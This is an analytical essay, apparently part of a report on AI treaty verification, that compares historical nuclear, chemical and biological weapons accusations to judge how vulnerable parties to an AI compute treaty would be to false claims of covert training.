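Accusations about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons go back to the 1950s, and several were wrong. A forger could fake a memo about anthrax as easily as one about AI chips. If parties to an AI treaty would be more tempting targets than parties to older treaties, the reason must be what happens after the accusation: how quickly someone can check it, what evidence the accused already has, and how much harm the claim does before anyone answers it.

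These accusations are an indirect guide to claims of covert AI training. Governments made most of them without relying on an insider, and in several cases no treaty bound the accused state. Many also seem to have been honest mistakes, though an innocent state needs much the same evidence to answer a mistake as a lie.

### Tunnels under a North Korean mountain

In August 1998, American newspapers reported a claim from American intelligence that North Korea was digging a nuclear complex into a mountain at Kumchang-ri. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, the United States grew suspicious when satellites photographed pipelines and tunnels there in 1989. Its suspicion grew when it learned that the army crew that had built North Korea's main nuclear complex was also working at this site. Quinones, a former State Department desk officer, argued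 in *North Korea’s Underground Construction* that intelligence officials had leaked the story to influence American policy. He had seen North Korea put all sorts of things underground and wanted an inspection before anyone drew conclusions.

North Korea belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had promised in a 1994 deal with Washington, the Agreed Framework, to stop producing plutonium in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. A new plutonium reactor would have broken the deal, but the Americans still had to negotiate for permission to inspect the caverns where they suspected one. Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Bars U.S. Access to Suspected Nuclear Site* describes 12 hours of talks in November that ended without agreement. North Korea said the caverns were for storing food and asked for $300 million for a visit. It dropped that demand in March 1999. Arms Control Association's *U.S.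 Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang* reports that it instead got help with growing potatoes, alongside food aid that Washington called purely humanitarian. NTI puts the food at 600,000 tons, worth about $300 million. Although the suspicion was false, it let North Korea bargain over access to the site.

Fourteen American specialists spent three days at North Korea's Kumchangni site in May 1999. According to the official account, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), the team chose its own route, measured and filmed every underground area, and saw almost nothing but bare rock. It found no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The technical review, summarised in FAS's *Kumchangni*, also found that the tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a plutonium reactor and badly designed for a plant to extract plutonium. A second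 team found the same empty tunnels a year later, according to the U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

The shape of the tunnels was stronger evidence than their emptiness, because North Korea could have removed equipment before the visit but could not have quickly made the rooms the wrong size for nuclear use. Sceptics pointed to satellite images of extra traffic before the visit, and the State Department replied that construction had not reached the stage when nuclear equipment would arrive. An operator accused of keeping 2,000 H100s in a warehouse could similarly rebut the claim if the building had never had the transformers and cooling for the roughly 2 MW they would need.

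The answer took ten months, nearly all spent arranging access, and covered one mountain. FAS notes that North Korea could still have turned the tunnels into a nuclear plant with large changes. A 1999 official policy review, hosted by the Belfer Center, found that the visit had settled some concerns but that serious ones remained about North Korea's nuclear work elsewhere. Those concerns proved justified in 2010, when North Korea showed American visitors a uranium enrichment plant it had built in secret. The general suspicion was right even though the specific accusation was mistaken, so one clean search may not restore an innocent state's reputation.

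### A tremor in western China

On 6 February 2026, American undersecretary of state Thomas DiNanno told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly exploded a nuclear device on 22 June 2020, muffling the blast in a large underground cavity. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American charge that China had broken its obligations as a signatory of the 1996 test ban. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for new American tests, which President Trump had announced the previous October. Neither country has ratified the test ban, but signatories have a general duty not to undermine a treaty's purpose.

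The treaty's monitoring network was already running, so the CTBTO, the outside body that operates it, had data from the day of the alleged test. Rodgers and Bermudez's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* quotes the CTBTO's first response, that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. Eleven days later, after American officials had given an exact time, CTBTO (2026) confirmed two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. Both statements can be true. The network reliably identifies explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller, so the CTBTO could not say what had caused them. Inspections under the treaty might find the cause, but they cannot take place until the treaty enters into force.

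Other analysts did not settle the question either. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal that could fit an explosion or an earthquake and said it could neither confirm nor refute the claim. Rodgers and Bermudez saw no significant change between satellite images of one tunnel area from March and June 2020, but the images covered only part of a large test site. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the network's old recordings with a more sensitive method and found 30 small events over three days, 12 of them on the day in question, in an area a little larger than France. Most happened during working hours, which suggests mining and other industry. An accuser who picked a day at random would probably have found some tremor in the region, though not necessarily one near the test site.

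The location is also disputed. *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, places the event beneath the test site. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese foreign policy institute JIIA, notes that the monitoring organisation's coordinates are more than 100 kilometres away. Those coordinates also put the two tremors about 60 kilometres apart. SWP attributes the second tremor to the cavity collapsing after the blast, which could not happen 60 kilometres away. But location errors of that size are plausible for such faint events, so the distance weakens SWP's explanation without ruling it out.

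SWP accepts that the evidence is inconclusive, but counts it against China that Beijing has offered no convincing explanation. That inference is weak. If a guilty government would respond with a bare denial 90% of the time and an innocent one 80% of the time, a denial raises the probability of guilt only from 24% to about 26%. China's refusal of an earlier American invitation to observe work at the Nevada test site is also weak evidence, since Russia refused too.

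China could do more than deny the charge by letting inspectors search the suspected tunnels. Kitov estimates that fully muffling a one-kiloton blast takes a cavity about 20 metres in radius, so inspectors could look for a chamber of roughly that size or its collapsed remains, though they would have to know which tunnels to enter. In September, American engineers set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect muffled tests, according to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). The experiment may help with the next dispute. Ten months after the accusation, no public evidence shows whether it was true, mistaken or invented.

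### Proving that weapons no longer exist

South Africa and Iraq both destroyed secret weapons without foreign witnesses and later had to convince the world that nothing was left. South Africa built six nuclear bombs, took them apart in 1990 and 1991, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It did not admit to the bombs until March 1993, after shredding many of the design documents. But it had kept the operating records of its uranium enrichment plant, and it let International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit any site they asked to see.

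The inspectors used the records to calculate how much bomb-grade uranium the plant could have produced and compared that with the amount South Africa had placed under safeguards. The two figures did not match at first, and narrowing the gap took months of work on old production data. In September 1993, about two years after South Africa joined the treaty, the agency reported that it had found no sign of an incomplete inventory or a surviving weapons programme. Few governments have questioned the result since.

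In April 1991 a UN Security Council resolution required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons for destruction under international supervision. That summer Iraq secretly destroyed much of what it had not declared and kept few records. It later told inspectors that it had made 8,500 litres of anthrax and poured it away. In January 2003 the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that there was no convincing evidence that the anthrax had been destroyed. Iraq dug up fragments of old bombs and offered soil for testing, but tests could not show how many litres had gone into the ground 12 years earlier.

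American investigators concluded after the invasion that Iraq really had destroyed the stocks in 1991. An Iraqi scientist told them that the anthrax had been disposed of in the ground near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces, and that nobody had dared to say so. Physical evidence therefore can't always settle an accusation, even one about physical material. South Africa could show how much material it had made and where it went, but Iraq could not. South Africa also had a friendlier audience, because it was ending apartheid and wanted good relations with the West, so its records don't fully explain why it was believed.

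A state that secretly trained a forbidden model and then deleted it, perhaps before joining a treaty, would be in Iraq's position unless it had given someone hashes of its training records beforehand.

### A ship in the Gulf and a factory in Khartoum

In late July 1993, American intelligence concluded that a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, was carrying two ingredients for poison gas to Iran. *Spy vs Spy* (van Heijst, 2018) presents the recollections of John Tkacik, then the State Department's chief intelligence analyst for China. The intelligence report identified a specific container, and customs officers in Singapore confirmed that the ship's papers listed it. American warships and aircraft followed the Yinhe to the Gulf. China denied the charge and at first refused a search. It then agreed to one in the Saudi port of Dammam, and the search found toys and ballpoint pens in the container.

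Inspectors then searched the remaining containers. Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says* reports that none of the 600 held the chemicals. The dispute had lasted about six weeks, and no treaty governed it because the Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force. The United States accepted the result but did not apologise, and some officials still believed that the crew had unloaded or dumped the cargo on the way. That was hard to reconcile with the fact that American military officers had watched the ship throughout its 12 hours in port at Jakarta. One senior official said that it did not matter whether the chemicals had ever been aboard, because other countries would see that the United States was willing to act.

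The Americans also wondered whether China had tricked them. Tkacik thought Chinese officials might have let false information slip where American intelligence would pick it up, but he could never establish whether it was a trap or bad luck. The Wisconsin Project's *China Caught Selling Poison Gas Ingredients to Iran* quotes James Lilley, a former ambassador to Beijing, who was sure it was a trap. For years, China cited the Yinhe whenever Washington accused it of anything else. A state cheating on an AI treaty could do this deliberately by spreading a rumour about an empty warehouse, welcoming the inspectors and then using their apology to discredit the next report. A verifier should therefore treat a clean search as evidence mainly about the place it searched.

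In the Al-Shifa case, by contrast, the accuser acted before any treaty inspection. In August 1998, 13 days after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, American cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan's capital. Officials said that a soil sample secretly taken near the plant contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. Rouhi (1999), in *Analytical credibility*, writes that the officials released no supporting details beyond this one sample, which a laboratory had analysed a month after it was collected. Sudan had joined no treaty that would have brought inspectors to the factory before the strike, and it acceded to the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1999.

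CBS News' *Sudan Plant* describes the thousands of medicine bottles that Sudan could show reporters in the ruins after the strike. The bottles proved that the factory made medicine, but it could also have made a nerve agent ingredient. Some senior American officials thought the evidence too thin to justify the strike, according to the Acronym Institute, but the White House rejected calls for an inquiry. A new soil sample could test the claim, because soil can keep traces of such chemicals for years, as Human Rights Watch's *Scientific First* (1993) had reported of the Kurdish village in Iraq. The chemist Thomas Tullius tested remains of the factory for its owner's lawyers. Three European laboratories found nothing to support the American account, according to an opinion article, ZNetwork's *The 25th anniversary of a shameful act of US state terrorism*. The American government never let outsiders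 test its own sample.

There is no agreed verdict on the American claim against the El-Shifa factory in Khartoum, which was destroyed. International Crimes Database's *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company et al. v. United States of America* treats the plant's innocence of terrorist links as proven, though the court that heard the owner's lawsuit in 2005 dealt only with whether it could hear the case. The New York Review of Books finds partial support for the American claim in a former al-Qaeda member's court testimony about chemical weapons work in Khartoum, but that testimony is weaker evidence about the factory than about the city. The charge was probably a mistake, and there is no sign that anyone planted the sample.

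### Germ warfare charges

In February 1952, during the Korean War, North Korea and China accused the United States of dropping insects that carried plague and other diseases. They displayed insects and containers, and captured American airmen confessed to taking part. The airmen withdrew the confessions after their release and described how their captors had extracted them. Of these cases, this one is the closest to a planted insider report, because a government produced false testimony from people who had served in the accused force.

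The United States asked for a Red Cross investigation of the germ warfare charges. China and North Korea refused, and the Soviet Union vetoed the proposal in the Security Council. China and North Korea instead accepted a commission of sympathetic scientists under the British biochemist Joseph Needham, which endorsed the charges largely on the basis of what its hosts told it. The only relevant treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, banned the use of germ weapons but had no inspectors, and the United States had not ratified it.

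The best evidence of fabrication appeared in 1998, when a Japanese newspaper published copies of Soviet documents and American researchers translated them. In one, from May 1953, the Soviet leadership told Mao Zedong that the accusations of American germ warfare in Korea were fictitious. Others described staged plague sites. The copies are handwritten and nobody has published the originals, so a few historians still defend the charges, and China has not withdrawn them. A memoir by Wu Zhili, a senior Chinese army doctor, published in 2013, suggests that the accusations began with a mistake. In his account, soldiers reported insects on the snow, leaders announced an attack before anyone had examined the evidence, and officials then had to make the evidence fit. A sincere error became a fabrication within weeks, so the distinction between the two should not be relied on too heavily.

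The "yellow rain" accusation seems to have been entirely mistaken. In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal poisons in Laos and Cambodia. The evidence was testimony from refugees, who had described yellow drops falling from the sky, and a few samples, at first a single leaf and stem. Both superpowers were by then parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, but the convention had no inspectors. UN experts could not enter the areas of the alleged attacks and reached no firm conclusion. The American biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues found that the yellow spots were full of pollen, and in 1984 they watched swarms of wild bees in Thailand produce similar showers of droppings. Other laboratories failed to find the poisons. By 1987 the case had largely collapsed, though the United States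 has never formally withdrawn it.

The Soviet Union could do little to clear itself, and scientists from the accusing country did most to refute the accusation. As in North Korea's case, the accusation was false but the country had committed a larger violation. The Soviet Union was secretly running an enormous biological weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

Russia's claims about Ukraine have been the fullest test of the Biological Weapons Convention. In March 2022, shortly after it invaded, Russia alleged that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were developing biological weapons. The laboratories existed, and the Pentagon had paid for work on them under a programme to secure dangerous germs and track disease. The dispute was over their purpose. Russia requested a formal consultative meeting under the convention, and the parties held it in Geneva that August and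 September. Ukraine and the United States answered Russia's questions, most of the states that took a position were unpersuaded by Russia's claims, and the meeting ended without consensus. The only earlier meeting of this kind, held in 1997 over Cuba's claim that an American aircraft had spread a crop pest, also ended without consensus.

Russia then became the first state to lodge a complaint with the Security Council under the convention. On 2 November, Russia and China voted for Russia's proposal for an investigation, three members voted against it and ten abstained. The documents Russia had published described ordinary disease research, and the timing suited its case for the war, so the charge looks invented or at least knowingly distorted. Russia still repeats it. Ukraine got a favourable vote within eight months but no finding of innocence, because the convention has no institution that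 could make one.

### What the resolved cases share

| Case | Named place | Object to look for | Agreed access | Time to a widely accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yinhe | One container | Two chemicals | Yes | About 6 weeks |
| Kumchang-ri | One mountain | Reactor or plutonium plant | Yes | About 10 months |
| South Africa | All its nuclear sites | Uranium | Yes | About 2 years |
| Yellow rain | Scattered villages | Yellow spots | No | About 6 years |
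| Iraq | Several dumping sites | Remains of weapons | Partial until the invasion | 13 years |
| Korean War | Scattered | Insects, containers | For invited sympathisers only | 46 years |
| Al-Shifa | One factory | Traces in soil | Only after its destruction | None |
| Chinese test | One test site | A cavity | No | None after 10 months |
| Ukrainian laboratories | Yes | None that would settle the purpose | No | None |

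The three cases settled fastest all had a named place, a physical object and agreed access. Of these, access depends most on politics. North Korea wanted food, China wanted its ship back, and South Africa wanted to end its isolation. A state that feared spying more than it valued such gains would have refused access, and the rest of the table shows how long disputes can last when that happens.

Each of the three accusations also concerned something that should still have been there when the inspectors arrived: cargo on a ship at sea, a reactor under construction, a stock of uranium. The Chinese test and the Iraqi anthrax were past events, as most alleged covert training runs would be. The cooling contractor's report names a place and a physical object, 2,000 chips, and a treaty would provide access within 24 hours, but the report says only that the chips were there for a week in the spring.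 A report that the chips are in the warehouse today would be far easier to refute. Verifiers could reasonably ask every witness whether the violation is still going on, but a planted witness would have reason to say that it has stopped.

### AI beside the three regimes

The ratings below are judgements drawn from these cases and from the draft treaty. The row on penalties concerns a state that accuses falsely.

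| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a plausible claim | Moderate: a suspicious site or tremor helps a lot | Low to moderate: a cargo or a soil sample | Low: any disease laboratory or outbreak | Low: any building with about 1 MW of power |
| Speed of a check, once inspectors have access | Days for a site, months for a whole programme | Days for a named cargo or site | Often no clear answer | Days at a declared site with good records; often no clear answer elsewhere |
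| Baseline records | Decades of uranium and plutonium accounts | Declared stocks and industrial plants | Yearly returns that many states do not file | None yet |
| Standing inspectorate | Yes | Yes | No | Only in draft |
| Penalty for a false accuser | Lost credibility; the test ban's rules on abuse are not in force | Perhaps the bill for the inspection | Lost credibility | Undecided |
| Value of a successful smear | High: sanctions or war | High if the accuser strikes first | Mostly propaganda so far | Potentially very high: a rival's chips and its lead |

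AI looks most like biology in the rows on cost, records and inspectors. In both fields, the same equipment can be used for permitted and forbidden work, which Vaynman and Volpe call low distinguishability. A serious breach can take place in an ordinary building. An accuser can point to a real facility and dispute only what happens inside it, as Russia did in Ukraine. Neither field has inspectors who could rule on an accusation.

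Accusations about AI resemble those about biological weapons less than they seem to, in at least two ways. A laboratory can grow a dangerous stock of germs from one vial, so last year's count of vials is a poor guide to this year's, whereas chips don't reproduce. An allegation of 2,000 hidden chips also gives a quantity that a verifier can look for in the factories' accounts. In that respect AI is closer to the nuclear field, where South Africa cleared itself by showing how much uranium it had made. The chips already missing when a treaty began would weaken the nuclear comparison. So would a low ceiling on training, because a violation that needs fewer chips is easier to hide.

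The other difference is that natural events can look like evidence of biological weapons. Bees produced the yellow rain, and the Korean charges began with insects found on snow. Every country has disease outbreaks that a hostile government could blame on a laboratory. An innocent pattern of power use or an unexplained purchase of cooling equipment might likewise be mistaken for evidence of covert AI training, but these are rarer, and a state that kept good records could explain them.

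A state with audited records would therefore be no easier to smear over a declared site than a party to the chemical convention, and perhaps harder. Claims about hidden sites would be closer to the biological case, especially under a low ceiling and in a treaty's first years, and there an AI treaty party would be a more tempting target than a nuclear or chemical one.

False biological weapons accusations have also brought their sponsors few material gains. Nobody imposed sanctions on the United States over Korea or on Ukraine over its laboratories. In the earlier payoff formula, a hidden sponsor facing a sceptical audience lost slightly when a believed report was worth 20 and gained when it was worth 100. Past germ warfare charges seem to have been worth closer to 20. The draft AI treaty would push the value towards 100 because it lets a state seize or destroy a rival's chips in an emergency,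 and Al-Shifa shows that a powerful accuser may act on a single soil sample. Accusations under an AI treaty could therefore be as easy to make as biological ones and have consequences as serious as nuclear ones.

The few known fabrications fit this reading. The Korean charges lasted 46 years before strong evidence emerged that they were made up, and the Iraqi defector known as Curveball admitted only in 2011 that he had invented the mobile germ laboratories that helped justify the 2003 invasion. Nuclear inspectors who had genuine letters for comparison needed only hours to recognise the forged Niger papers. A successful fabrication would appear in the record as a true accusation or an honest mistake, so nobody can say how many there have been in any of the three fields.
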